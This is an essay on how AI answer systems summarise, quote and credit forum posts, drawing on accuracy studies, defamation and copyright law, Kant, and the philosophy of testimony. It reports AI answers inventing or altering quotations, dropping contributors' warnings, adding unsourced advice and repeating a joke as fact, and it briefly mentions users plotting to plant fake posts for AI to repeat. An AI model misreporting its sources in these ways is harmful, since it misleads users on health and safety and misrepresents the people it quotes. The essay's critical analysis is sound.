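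The tip proved hard to remove. On 12 June, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) called it a "persistent recommendation" of the feature. 9to5Google reported that AI Overviews had begun taking the tip from news articles about the original mistake. The journalists had repeated the advice to show how bad it was, and the system now used their articles to support it.

Google's answer gave the tip as its own, without mentioning a forum, so it misled most readers about glue but not about Fucksmith. If it had begun "A Reddit user recommends", it would also have presented a man who was joking as someone who cooks with glue. The previews that Google announced in 2026 can show a handle beside a quotation, which makes that kind of mistake easier.

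Some contributors want an AI system to take them literally. Daily Dot recalled during the glue affair that Reddit users had plotted to feed the AI fake posts after the site's deal with Google in February 2024. Someone who plants a false tip hoping an AI system will repeat it can hardly complain when it does. Fucksmith could not have had that plan, because he wrote his comment about ten years before the deal.

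### How often AI answers misreport their sources

The most direct evidence on forum posts comes from Goyal and colleagues. They used two AI checkers to compare 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers responses with the comments each response quoted, the comments it listed without quoting, and the eight other comments from the retrieved threads that were closest to the claim in meaning. One checker found no support for 28.8% of the claims and the other found none for 11.0%, but only 8.7% were unsupported according to both. Both found the most unsupported claims in answers about money. The figures show that Reddit Answers sometimes makes claims its sources don't support, but the checkers disagreed too much to establish how often.

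They also measure something narrower than misrepresentation. An unsupported claim misrepresents nobody if it is advice that the system added without attributing it to anyone. And a claim can have support and still distort a post. The sentence about forum users who report good results from stopping, "including some who stopped all at once", would probably pass both checkers, because the thread has a comment matching each half. A checker of this kind tests whether the text supports the claim. It isn't designed to detect a missing warning, and it may accept a joke as support, so the glue tip might have passed too.

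Studies of Google's AI Overviews are larger but leave forums out. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, about half of them on sport. They split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each claim against all the pages its overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Of all claims, 7.0% had no basis in the pages and 2.7% contradicted them. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The researchers excluded Reddit and other social platforms because software has trouble collecting their pages.

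Health questions produced much worse results. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 of them to Google in September 2026. They then checked 12,175 statements against the pages cited for them, using a classifier, a model trained to sort statements into supported and unsupported. The classifier found support for 47.1%. It had been stricter than human coders on a test sample, so the researchers corrected the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. This study also left out social media threads, because the researchers couldn't scrape them.

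The health questions were longer and more complicated than the trending searches, and the researchers used a different kind of checker, so these two studies don't show that Google's health answers are four times less faithful than its others.

Agnoli and colleagues also found that overviews with better-supported statements scored no higher on doctors' criteria for a good answer. One possible explanation they give is that the system writes its answer first and then looks for matching pages. If so, a link may credit a page's author with advice the system did not take from that page.

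The best evidence on direct quotations comes from news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that they had collected from free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The EBU and the BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently invented two quotes and altered a third. The assistants were probably already improving, because the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Models have changed a great deal since, so these rates are weak evidence of how well today's systems quote a forum.

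In *Disentangling Threads*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people who had worked on projects analysing qualitative data, such as interviews, and showed them a mock-up of an AI tool for studying a Reddit discussion. One participant feared that a summary might "lose some of the fine details that make the difference". The team had labelled the comments by hand and asked participants to imagine that an AI had done it, so the interviews show what people expected from such a tool, not how often it would make mistakes. None of these studies measured how often AI answers take a forum joke seriously or leave out a contributor's warning.

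### What the law protects

Contributors whose words an AI answer distorts might first turn to copyright law. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gives authors a right of integrity, which lets them object to distortions of their work that would damage their "honor or reputation". In Britain the right covers written works, and an original post of some length could qualify. US federal law grants it only for certain works of visual art, such as paintings and sculptures. Even in Britain, a summary that restates only a post's advice in new words may not count as altering the work. Reddit's user agreement also has contributors waive their moral rights, which include the right of integrity, although some countries, including France, don't allow such waivers.

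Defamation law covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation, and a false quotation can be such a statement. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations that he said a journalist had made up. The US Supreme Court held that changing a speaker's words does not amount to a knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. That distinction is close to the one between a fair paraphrase and a distortion.

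A claimant must also show that readers would take the statement to be about him. Using his handle may be enough if people know who uses it. A reference to "forum users" will almost never be enough, because courts generally let members of a group sue only when the group is so small that the statement seems to refer to each of them.

Many US states also recognise a claim called false light, against someone who publicises a false and highly offensive portrayal of a person. The claimant doesn't have to prove damage to his reputation, which could help someone if an answer attributes views to him that he finds repugnant. But he must still be identifiable, and he usually has to show that the publisher knew the portrayal was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

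The woman with the sleeping pills would almost certainly fail on all of these grounds. The pharmacist might have a defamation case if he had posted under his own name and an answer reported that he advised people to stop all at once.

### Whether an unnamed contributor is wronged

If misrepresentation wronged people only by damaging their reputations, the woman would have no moral complaint either, because nobody connects the sentence with her. This view has a good deal in its favour. It explains why misquoting a politician on the eve of an election is worse than misquoting a stranger in a pub, and it avoids the conclusion that people wrong each other every time they garble something they read online. Reputation can also matter to contributors who use a handle, since regulars may stop trusting a name that keeps appearing beside bad advice. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of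 adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

But suppose a manager collects unsigned comments on a new rota, and one woman writes, "Fine for people without children." At the staff meeting, he announces that somebody finds the rota fine. She is off sick that day and never hears about the meeting, and nobody can tell who wrote the comment. Her reputation hasn't suffered, but she seems to have a complaint against him, because she meant that the rota was hard on parents and he used her comment to say it was fine.

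A defender of the reputation view could reply that he wronged the people he misled at the meeting and the parents who now face a bad rota. Suppose the company drops the rota the next morning for unrelated reasons, so his announcement affects nobody. The complaint shrinks but doesn't seem to disappear.

The better explanation is that he disrespected her choice of what to say. People choose their words partly to decide what they will stand behind, and he attributed to her a view she had taken care not to express. The woman on the forum made a similar choice when she added a warning, instead of writing only that she slept well, because she didn't want anyone to hurry. An answer that uses her experience as evidence for stopping all at once encourages the haste she warned against. Her never finding out makes little difference to what she was owed, just as the man who secretly read his neighbour's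 letters wronged his neighbour although she never knew. Not knowing spares the woman on the forum some annoyance, but it also prevents her from correcting the answer.

Disrespect seems to require a person with the wrong attitude, but a language model presumably feels no contempt for the poster, and its developers have never heard of her. People can still fail to respect others through carelessness. A clinic that keeps mixing up blood samples because it won't pay for proper labels treats its patients badly, even if nobody there wishes them ill. A company that knows its answers often drop warnings, and makes no serious effort to stop this, is in much the same position. If the company has taken reasonable care and a summary still goes wrong, the poster can ask for a correction but has little to resent. Whom she should ask depends on whose testimony the answer is.

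Someone could accept all this and still deny that the answer is about the individual poster. "Forum users report good results" describes a group, and an average of many posts represents nobody in particular. On this view, the poster has no more grounds for complaint than a family with three children has when a newspaper reports that the average family has 1.8.

A summary can misreport an individual or only the group as a whole. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they want a bypass. If he records one woman's "no" as a "yes", she can object that he misreported her, even though the total hardly changes. If he records every answer correctly but adds them up wrongly, he misleads his readers without misreporting any one person.

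The sleeping-pill answer resembles the misrecorded "no". The system treated a joke as a report of success, and a slow, supervised withdrawal as a case of simply stopping. Only two people are behind "forum users", so each accounts for half of what the stranger learns. If the system had drawn on 4,000 posts and misread hers, she would have the same kind of complaint, but it would be about as serious as one misrecorded answer in a large survey.

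A summary can misdescribe a community even if it represents each post correctly, for example by leaving out a disagreement. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI summaries of social media discussions changed readers' impressions of what the majority thought. A forum that has spent years warning against sudden withdrawal would have reason to object if AI answers made it look relaxed about the danger. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have a complaint separate from those of its members.

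The woman's complaint is modest, and it doesn't depend on settling that, because the answer misreported her post. She has lost nothing that money would restore, but she could reasonably ask the company either to put the eight months, the doctor and the warning back into the answer or to stop using her experience.

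## Speaking in another person's name

If the company put the eight months, the doctor and the warning back into its answer, it would no longer misrepresent the woman with the sleeping pills. She could still object if it offered her story to strangers as her advice to them. This is a separate complaint, because someone can speak for another person accurately but without authority. For example, a man in a restaurant might order the fish for his wife, who is sitting beside him and was about to order it herself. Nobody believes anything false about her, but she may well be annoyed because the order was up to her.

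An exact quotation can do the same. A woman writes to her local paper in favour of a new school. Campaigners reprint the whole letter on a leaflet, with her name at the top, and deliver it to 4,000 homes. The letter and the opinion are hers, but she only chose to write to a newspaper. Now people treat her as one of the campaigners and stop her in the chemist's to ask what she plans to do about the traffic.

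A proxy speaks on behalf of another person, the principal, so that the words count as the principal's. When the words state a fact, philosophers call this proxy assertion. The principal is answerable for the words, meaning others can rightly ask her to defend, correct or withdraw them. The campaigners had no authority to speak for the letter-writer, so she isn't answerable for the leaflet, but people still ask her to answer for it.

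In August 2025, Grammarly, whose software corrects people's writing, launched Expert Review, a feature that offered AI-generated suggestions under the names of writers such as Stephen King and Carl Sagan, according to Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* adds that the list included obscure academics and that the company had apparently asked none of the people on it. The journalist Julia Angwin filed a proposed class action on 11 March 2026, and Grammarly withdrew the feature. Her suit, as quoted in *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors for ‘Expert Review’*, accuses the company of using experts' published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give". Angwin also found it appalling that her name was "giving people terrible advice", according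 to *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026).

Bad advice under Angwin's name misrepresents her. But even if the software had produced exactly the edits she would have made, it would have done so without her ever agreeing to edit strangers' drafts.

### Kant on unauthorised reprinting

Immanuel Kant tried to explain this kind of wrong in *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books* (1785), an essay on book piracy. Printers in eighteenth-century Germany often reissued successful books without permission, including Kant's. He rejected the argument, made by most opponents of the practice, that it was theft of intellectual property, because an author still has his thoughts however many copies a pirate prints, and a buyer owns his copy outright.

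He argued instead that in a book the author speaks to the public, and the paper only carries the speech. A publisher delivers that speech in the author's name. In effect, he tells readers that a writer is addressing them through him, and adds on his own account, "I answer for nothing". Publishing is therefore the author's business, which the publisher conducts for him. Anyone who conducts another person's business in that person's name and against his will must hand over the profits and make good any loss. A pirate publisher does this, so he owes both.

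Kant held that a pirate who bought his copy fairly still has no right to reprint it. Owning a thing, he argued, gives a person the right to stop others from interfering with it, but never a right to make somebody do something for him. Someone who publishes a speech in the author's name claims this second kind of right, because he commits the author to answer for the speech. Only an agreement with the author can give him that right. Kawohl, in *Commentary on Kant's essay "On the Injustice of Reprinting Books" (1785)*, calls the offence "agency without authority" and quotes Kant's shorter version of 1797, in which the pirate speaks in the author's name "without a mandate to that effect".

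This argument helps contributors less than they might hope. Kant held that once an author has handed his business to a publisher, the publisher bears any loss from piracy. He also let the publisher transfer the right to publish to someone else. On this reading, Reddit resembles the lawful publisher, Google has taken over part of the business with Reddit's permission, and a scraper is the pirate. Kant's argument would then support Reddit's lawsuits better than a contributor's complaint against Reddit.

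But Kant also gave the author a right that no contract can transfer, the right to have his speech delivered to the public only as his own. In a footnote he added that an author may stop someone from reading his book to the public without his consent. Goh (2025), in *A Biography of I. Kant*, traces these rights to the author's dignity as a person and concludes that piracy wrongs the author as well as the publisher. That seems the better reading of the essay as a whole, though Kant's remarks on damages suggest otherwise.

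Few lawyers followed Kant. The jurist Josef Kohler, whom Kawohl quotes, wrote in 1907 that the idea of an author speaking through every copy was "the fantastic concoction of a wholly unjuristic mind". Kawohl's explanation is partly that the next generation of German authors wanted to earn a living from writing, and a property right offered them more than a right over who spoke in their name. This explains why the theory had so little influence on copyright law, but it doesn't refute what Kant thought about speaking in someone's name.

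### What Kant allowed

Near the end of the essay, Kant makes an exception that matters a great deal for AI answers. If someone abridges, enlarges or revises another person's book so heavily that it would be wrong to keep the original author's name on it, he may publish the result under his own name without anyone's permission, because a new author is now speaking. Kant treats translations the same way, since a translation is different speech even if the thoughts are identical.

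An AI answer that tells the stranger, in its own voice, to cut down slowly with a doctor's help is like the revised book. It may owe a good deal to the woman's post, but it does not speak in her name. In permitting revision, however, Kant assumes that the reviser puts his own name to the book and answers for its contents. A company that restated forum advice in this way, then told a dissatisfied reader to complain to the forum, would be relying on the exception without meeting its condition.

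The exception also limits AI companies, because under it a revised book may not appear under the original author's name. An answer that shortens the woman's post to "taper gradually" and puts her handle beside it has rewritten her speech but still presents her as the speaker. On Kant's view, a company could deliver her words as she wrote them, if it had a mandate, or rewrite them and remove her name. The no-endorsement rule in Creative Commons licences makes a similar distinction.

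### Copyright as a right over one's own speech

Abraham Drassinower, a law professor at the University of Toronto, defends a modern version of the speech-based view. His abstract, reproduced in York University's *Prof Drassinower On "Copyright Infringement As Compelled Speech"*, defines a copyrighted work as a communicative act and infringement as disposing of another person's speech without her authorization. On this view, the infringer compels her to speak.

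IP Osgoode, a legal blog, reported a talk in which he used this view to explain why two people who independently write identical works don't infringe each other's rights. Each has spoken for himself. The view also explains why people may copy a work in order to comment on it, since an author's right to speak has to leave room for everyone else's. A theory based on the market value of works would have trouble explaining either rule. For AI answers, his view suggests that quoting the man's joke to warn against it is different from simply passing his sentence on, because the warning replies to the man, while the repetition only gives him a new audience.

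Scholars discussed Drassinower's book *What's Wrong with Copying?* at a Notre Dame roundtable in 2015, and notes from the event, *Session II* (2015), record some awkward cases. In one, a photographer sold the rights to a picture, later made another much like it, and was found to have infringed his own work when the buyer sued, although nobody had made him say anything. Another is work for hire, where the law can treat an employer as the author of work the public takes to be the employee's. The notes also include the objections that an author's intentions are a poor guide, and that whether someone speaks as an author or merely for one depends on how the audience understands it.

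The photographer's case is a serious objection to the theory as a description of copyright law, which seems to follow ownership even when the owner is not the speaker. It is a weaker objection to the moral claim that people should decide when they speak and to whom. According to *Notre Dame Roundtable, What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015), the historian Mark Rose remarked that Drassinower was telling a philosophical story and not a historical one. The point about audiences is separately useful, since an AI company may lead its readers to think that a contributor is advising them even if it doesn't intend to speak for anyone.

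### One post made to speak for a group

Kant had single authors in mind, but AI answers often use a post to show what patients or parents think. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Alcoff (1991) asked when we may speak for people unlike us, especially those with less power. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote about Native women's lives in the first person. Native writers asked her to "move over" because her books were making it harder for them to be heard, and she agreed.

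Alcoff doubts that anyone can neatly separate speaking for people from speaking about them, because both represent those people to others. But she rejects speaking only for oneself, because that would abandon people who can't make themselves heard. She asks would-be speakers to examine their motives, how their own position affects what they say, whom they are accountable to, and what effects their words will have. An AI company that summarises what patients say would have most trouble with accountability, since the patients usually don't know it is speaking about them.

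In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), the Stanford philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that people become informal representatives when an audience takes them to speak for others, whether or not they want to or even know about it. She gives the example of Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica. When her class at an American university discusses growing up Black in the United States, her white classmates all turn to her. They are wrong to do so, but from then on what she says will affect how they see Black Americans. Even if she protests that she speaks only for herself, they may go on treating her as a spokesperson.

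Salkin lists some signs that a person has become a group's informal representative: an audience attributes the person's statements to the group, treats the person as a credible source about it, relies on the person to learn what its members want, or invites the person to stand in for those members. Her main interest is politics, but she says informal representation can occur on any subject.

A father writes on a parenting forum that a special school was the right choice for his autistic daughter. He knows that parents disagree strongly about such schools, so he writes only about her. An AI answer then quotes him word for word, with his handle, under the heading "What parents say". Readers will naturally assume that other parents share his view, and rely on it. Some of those parents will be furious with him because he seems to be speaking for them.

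The company can lead readers to treat a forum poster as a representative without believing that he is one. Salkin distinguishes the audience that takes someone for a representative from a third party that makes this more likely. During the Montgomery bus boycott, the city's mayor met three little-known Black ministers and announced that they had agreed to a settlement on segregated seating. He knew that Martin Luther King was the boycotters' spokesman, but hoped that others would accept the ministers in King's place. The heading "What parents say" can have the same effect, even if the company doesn't share the mayor's bad faith.

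Salkin thinks an audience should ask whether the person knows enough to speak for the group and whether it is fair to put him in that position. A reader who sees one sentence and a heading has little information to answer these questions. The company chose the sentence and wrote the heading, so it should do most of the asking.

Other parents can complain too. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, warns that a representative may mischaracterise a group, draw attention to some members at the expense of others, or take the place of someone better suited. A system that favours comments with the most votes makes the second danger worse. The father can do little about any of this. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom audiences keep treating as spokespersons even though both they and their group say they are not. The father can't even object, because he probably never sees the answer.

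### Why a licence to copy is not enough

The case for contributors is that offering someone's words to a new reader as her advice to that reader means acting in her name. Acting in her name requires her authority, and permission to copy the words doesn't supply it. A company that does this without that authority therefore wrongs her.

A person can sometimes speak for someone else without authority. For example, a passer-by can tell an ambulance crew that an unconscious cyclist would want his wife to be told. The passer-by acts for the cyclist's sake, in an emergency, and stops speaking for him as soon as he wakes up. This exception doesn't cover an AI company that quotes a contributor, because the company acts for its users rather than for the contributor.

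Kant's own view raises a difficulty for the claim about licences. He lets a publisher transfer its rights, and contributors authorised Reddit to show their posts to the public, so Google can probably show them too, if that is all it does. But suppose a doctor sells a radio station the right to rebroadcast her old phone-in programmes, and the station cuts the tapes into clips and plays them to listeners who ring up with symptoms. Although every clip is genuine and the station has paid for the right to broadcast it, the station has made her act as doctor to callers she has never heard. She could fairly say that she didn't agree to these consultations when she sold the recordings.

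An AI system does much the same when it selects a line from an old thread and presents it as the contributor's advice on a new question. A contract could explicitly authorise this, just as the doctor could agree to the clips, but a general permission to reproduce, display and adapt a post doesn't obviously do so.

### Reporting someone and speaking for her

The most serious objection a company could raise is that its answers only report what people wrote. Suppose a man wants to buy Anna's old car. Her brother might tell him, "Anna said last month that she wanted four thousand for it," or he might say, "Anna will take four thousand." Both statements may be accurate. If he says the first, he is responsible for the accuracy of his report, and the buyer still has to ask Anna. If he says the second, he has committed his sister, and the buyer can turn up with the money and expect the keys.

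Summary is usually a kind of reporting. Giltrow's *Vagrant Voices* treats it as a form of citation and draws on research showing that people cite others in conversation to position themselves. The person reporting therefore uses the words for her own purpose, and others can ask her why she chose them. "A forum user wrote in 2024 that she stopped over eight months with her doctor's help" is such a report. Like the librarian's account of the thread, it has to be accurate but doesn't need the woman's permission.

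So the objection holds for a large share of AI answers, probably most of those that mention contributors. But it does not hold for an answer that replies to "How should I stop?" with only the woman's sentence, under a heading such as "Expert Advice". Readers will think she is telling them what to do. If the advice turns out badly, the company can say that it merely passed on her words, as Kant's publisher does. But the publisher could say this because the author had agreed to take responsibility for the words. A company without such an agreement is responsible for presenting her post as a reply to that question.

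Another objection is that people who post in public invite others to repeat them. The pharmacist surely hoped that later visitors would read his warning about seizures, so it would be odd of him to protest when an answer quotes it to someone who has taken the pills for years. Posting does seem to give others a limited authority, which comes from the purpose of the post and not from the site's terms. It covers repeating the warning, or the father's story about his daughter, to readers in roughly the situation that the post was about, but not presenting the pharmacist as a general adviser on insomnia or the father as a voice for parents.

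It is doubtful that silence can extend that authority. According to the introduction to the Cambridge edition of Kant's essay *On the wrongfulness of unauthorized publication of books*, an editor, J. H. Tieftrunk, included one of Kant's later books in a collection. When the authorised publisher sued, Tieftrunk argued that he had sent Kant the proofs and that Kant had not objected. That argument is not available for forum contributors, because they aren't sent proofs.

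Crediting an answer to a handle can still be a way of speaking in someone's name, because that requires a speaker but not a legal name. Goh describes how novels were published as "by a lady", or "by the author of" an earlier book, so that readers would treat the work as one person's without learning whose. A handle does this more effectively, since it connects years of posts and readers can often write to the person behind it. She may have to defend herself to people whose opinion matters to her over an answer she never gave, even if none of them knows her legal name. The case for saying that a handle names nobody is stronger when the account no longer exists and the answer credits only "a former user". Nobody can then approach the contributor, though she could still recognise her own words and object to their use.

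### How far the argument reaches

Of the three uses, quotation is the most open to the charge of speaking in another person's name. Quoting exactly is no defence, because an exact quotation gives the strongest impression that the contributor is speaking. But the fault lies in the presentation, which a company can easily correct. It can write "posted on a forum in 2024, in reply to someone else" above the quotation, drop headings that present the contributor as an expert or a spokesman, and give its own answer to the user's question before quoting anyone.

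The argument is weaker against attributed summaries. "Some users stopped gradually" is a report, and readers can't take their questions to "some users". The argument is stronger when the system presents advice as coming from a named contributor, or when "parents say" is based on one father's comment and links to it. A summary of 500 parents that includes their disagreements doesn't make any one of them the spokesman.

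The objection to speaking in another person's name doesn't cover absorption, where the woman's post has only helped to train a model. The model's answers aren't given in her name, and no reader will come to her with questions about them. They resemble Kant's revised book, with the developer in place of the reviser. Drassinower's theory doesn't easily condemn them either, because using her post to produce an answer that nobody hears as her speech hardly compels her to speak. She may still object to training on other grounds, such as the lack of credit or payment.

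## Testimony: whose word an AI answer is

The stranger who reads in an AI answer that forum users had good results from stopping their sleeping pills might want to ask somebody how they know. The woman who tapered over eight months never claimed that, and nobody at the AI company wrote the sentence. Whom he should ask matters to contributors, because if the sentence is their testimony, they should be the ones to defend or retract it.

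Testimony here means telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word, as people do when they give the time or pass on news.

### What a teller takes on

A review of Richard Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* begins with Sang-Hee telling the reviewer that a shop closes early that evening. The reviewer believes her and changes plans. If the shop actually stays open until ten, the reviewer can complain to Sang-Hee. If the reviewer had instead seen that the lights were off and wrongly concluded that the shop was closed, there would be nobody to complain to.

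Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that when one person tells another something, the speaker explicitly takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it. The speaker must take on this responsibility freely and knowingly, so nobody can give their word by accident. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, defends a version in which telling someone something is inviting them to trust you. On his definition, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer something if and only if he recognises that she asserts it intending this very recognition to give him access to a prima facie entitlement to believe it. A prima facie entitlement is a good reason that other facts can override. Say a man looks as if he needs the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. He now has a good reason to believe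 it is noon, though knowing that her watch runs fast would override it. If he treats her words as no reason at all, he slights her. A bystander who overhears and ignores her doesn't slight her, because she didn't invite him to trust her.

The invitation also puts a burden on her. If someone challenges the man, he can ask her for a reason to believe that it is noon, and if she has none, he can complain that she misled him. Hinchman holds that only the person she told can make this complaint. People sometimes use this to avoid having to justify what they say. In one of his examples, Stephen and Anna are on their way home from her parents' house, and he thinks she was cruel to her mother. Telling her so would start a row, so he says, as if to himself, that some of the remarks did seem a bit cruel. Anna learns what he thinks, but he hasn't invited her to take his word for it, so she isn't entitled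 to demand that he justify it.

### Eavesdroppers on the thread

Benjamin McMyler argues in *The epistemic significance of address* (2013) that only the people a speaker addresses, not those who overhear her, can leave it to her to justify what they believe on her word. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, explains this by comparing it to a promise. If a man promises his sister that he will paint her kitchen, a neighbour who overhears has some evidence that the kitchen will soon be painted, but can't demand that the man paint it.

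A person who asks an AI system for advice is in much the same position as the neighbour. The woman with the sleeping pills was replying to somebody on a forum. She didn't invite the stranger who gets her advice from an AI system two years later to trust her, and she can't ask him how long he has taken the pills or whether he has a doctor.

Some forum readers are more than eavesdroppers, though. Hinchman allows that a writer may tell a journal's readers something without knowing who they are, and a contributor can likewise address anyone who later opens the thread. But the stranger didn't open it, so he is more like a man who hears the gist of a café conversation from a friend who overheard it. He doesn't know who was serious, or whether somebody at the table disagreed.

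Address matters partly because speakers adjust what they say to their listeners. Nickel borrows a case from the philosopher Krista Lawlor in which Henrik looks at some leftovers and Serena assures him they are still edible. If he has recently had food poisoning, he may need fresher food than she would, and she can take this into account when she answers. If Henrik instead read her belief with a brain-wave detector, as Nickel imagines, he would learn only that the food meets her standards. An AI system that takes a line from an old thread works more like the detector, because the contributor meant her words to be good enough for somebody else.

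Lawlor, however, thinks bystanders have the same right to challenge a speaker as addressees do. Nickel cites a 2015 study by John Turri as some evidence that people don't ordinarily credit bystanders with this right, but he suspects the reason is privacy. It is intrusive to demand an explanation from someone who wasn't talking to you, even if she has good reasons for what she said.

If Nickel is right, the distinction should be weaker on a public forum, where anyone with an account may reply. A stranger who follows the link to the thread could then fairly ask the woman how she managed her eight months. But he could ask her only about what she wrote. Even if Lawlor is right about bystanders, she doesn't have to explain why forum users do well when they stop all at once.

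### Testimony as evidence

On a rival view, a statement is just evidence, like a thermometer reading. The hearer considers how often people like the speaker are right about the subject, weighs the statement against whatever else he knows, and is responsible for the conclusion he draws. The evidence is equally good whether or not the speaker was talking to him. Overheard remarks can even be more convincing, as Hinchman concedes. That may be why many people like forum advice, since the contributors weren't trying to sell them anything.

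The evidence view has an advantage when a trusted person turns out to be a fraud. Nickel's example is Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose university found in 2011 that he had based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students had good reason to believe him, since he was highly trained, journals had vetted his papers, and he had a reputation to lose. He had taken responsibility for his claims, but many were false. A critic of the assurance view can say that these people needed an independent check on his data.

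That is also good advice for the stranger. When he decides whether to believe an AI answer, how often such answers are right should matter more to him than who has vouched for this one. The evidence view is less able to explain his position if the answer misleads him. He will think that somebody owes him an explanation, but the evidence view treats the answer like a thermometer reading, and nobody expects a thermometer to explain itself. A person can use the evidence view to decide what to believe and the assurance view to decide whom to hold to account.

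The views agree that the woman isn't answerable to the stranger for what he does with her post, since he is responsible for what he makes of it if it is only evidence, and she gave it to other people if it was an assurance.

### Passing a challenge back

Nickel describes a man whose friend Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. When a third person, Macy, challenges this, the man can reply that Frost told him, without having to search the shelves himself. Frost is then responsible for justifying the claim. Philosophers call this passing the buck. If Frost heard the claim from somebody else, he may be able to pass the challenge on to that person.

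Defenders of the assurance view think this habit of passing challenges back supports them, because a man who had merely treated Frost's words as evidence would have to defend his own conclusion. Sanford Goldberg disagrees and, according to Baker and Clark (2017) in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, uses the same habit to argue that testimony can be a unique source of knowledge even if it rests on ordinary evidence. Baker and Clark reply by distinguishing a weaker from a stronger notion of passing the buck. Their dispute is about what makes testimony a source of knowledge. For responsibility, it is enough that people do pass challenges back and that this is often fair.

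Passing a question back to the original speaker stops being fair when somebody has changed the claim while repeating it. Suppose a mechanic tells Ruth that she can drive her car home if she stays below thirty miles an hour. Ruth tells her son that the mechanic says the car is fine, and he takes it on the motorway. When the steering starts to shake and he asks how anyone could call this car fine, Ruth can't send him to the mechanic for an answer. The mechanic can explain why the car was safe at low speed, but he never said it was fine, so Ruth has to defend or withdraw that claim herself. If she had repeated the speed limit, she could have passed the question back and would have answered only for reporting the mechanic's advice correctly.

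Small changes of wording don't have this effect. "Keep it under thirty" is a different sentence from the mechanic's, but his reasons support it just as well. One can test a change by asking whether a full defense of the original claim would also defend the new one. "One user took most of a year to stop" passes, because the woman's own story is enough to support it. "Stopping gradually works" fails, because she could prove every detail of her eight months without showing that the method works for other people.

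AI answers can therefore break the chain even when they link to the thread. The stranger can follow the link to the woman's post, but he won't find anyone there who can justify the general claim.

### Posts under a handle

Most contributors write under a handle, which affects how much they vouch for. Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, counts a writer as anonymous if she has in some way hidden her identity, so that her readers can't find out who she is and she can reasonably expect that they won't. This covers most people who post under an invented name.

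Goldberg starts from the pressures that keep ordinary speakers careful. Someone who makes irresponsible claims may lose her friends' trust or her colleagues' respect. Readers who have never met a New York Times reporter still have reason to believe her, because the paper checks what she writes and has a reputation to protect. Most of these pressures are gone when nobody knows who is speaking, and both speaker and audience know this. Someone who asserts something ordinarily gives what Goldberg calls a "promise" that she is in a position to know it, but an anonymous speaker promises less.

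This probably applies most to an account that someone created for a single comment, because the owner of a long-standing handle has a reputation on the forum to lose.

Goldberg lists four kinds of information that people use to judge a claim: what they know about the speaker, how she made it, how plausible its content is, and the context. Someone reading the sleeping-pill thread knows little about the woman, but he can see her tone, her other comments and the replies. Someone reading an AI summary sees almost none of this and has to judge by the content alone. He is unlikely to be good at that, because people tend to ask about subjects they don't understand.

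The stranger does know which company's product he is using. The company's name can reassure him as the newspaper's name reassures its readers, so he may trust the sentence more than anybody on the forum would have trusted an unknown woman's comment. She offered advice under a handle to people who knew how far to trust one, so she can't owe the stranger the extra assurance he gets from the company's name.

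### The system's own word

One possibility is that an AI answer is the word of the AI system itself. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give some reasons to take this seriously. Developers train chatbots to give true and useful information, so the purpose of a chatbot's sentences is arguably to inform people. A chatbot can also switch between apparent assertion and fiction, and users worry about false statements only in the first case. And it does much of what people expect of someone who has made a claim, such as giving reasons for it and retracting it when shown that it was wrong. Chatbots have become better at all this since 2024.

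Many philosophers doubt that chatbots make assertions, because they think an asserter needs beliefs, intentions and some grasp of what the audience thinks. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whose argument Williams and Bayne report, add that others must be able to sanction the asserter, so losing credibility must be bad for her. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The device responds to criticism but has no interests that criticism could harm, so it seems odd to say it makes assertions. They see little reason to think current chatbots are different in this respect.

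As a compromise, Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are capable of what they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day has proto-asserted that she went to the zoo. She has done something like asserting it, although she may not meet all the conditions for assertion.

More recently, *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested language models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe it is raining". Such a sentence could be true, but it is strange to assert because asserting something presents the speaker as believing it or having grounds for it. The models ranked these sentences between coherent ones and contradictions, as a competent speaker would. Their written reasoning suggests that they did so by recalling a known rule about this paradox. The result makes it harder to claim that models know nothing about what assertion requires of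 people, but it doesn't establish that a model has accepted those requirements.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026) leaves the question about beliefs open. It classifies AI systems as epistemic agents because of their effects on people's knowledge. This is a sensible way to study the effects of AI, but a system can greatly influence what people believe without being able to take responsibility for that influence.

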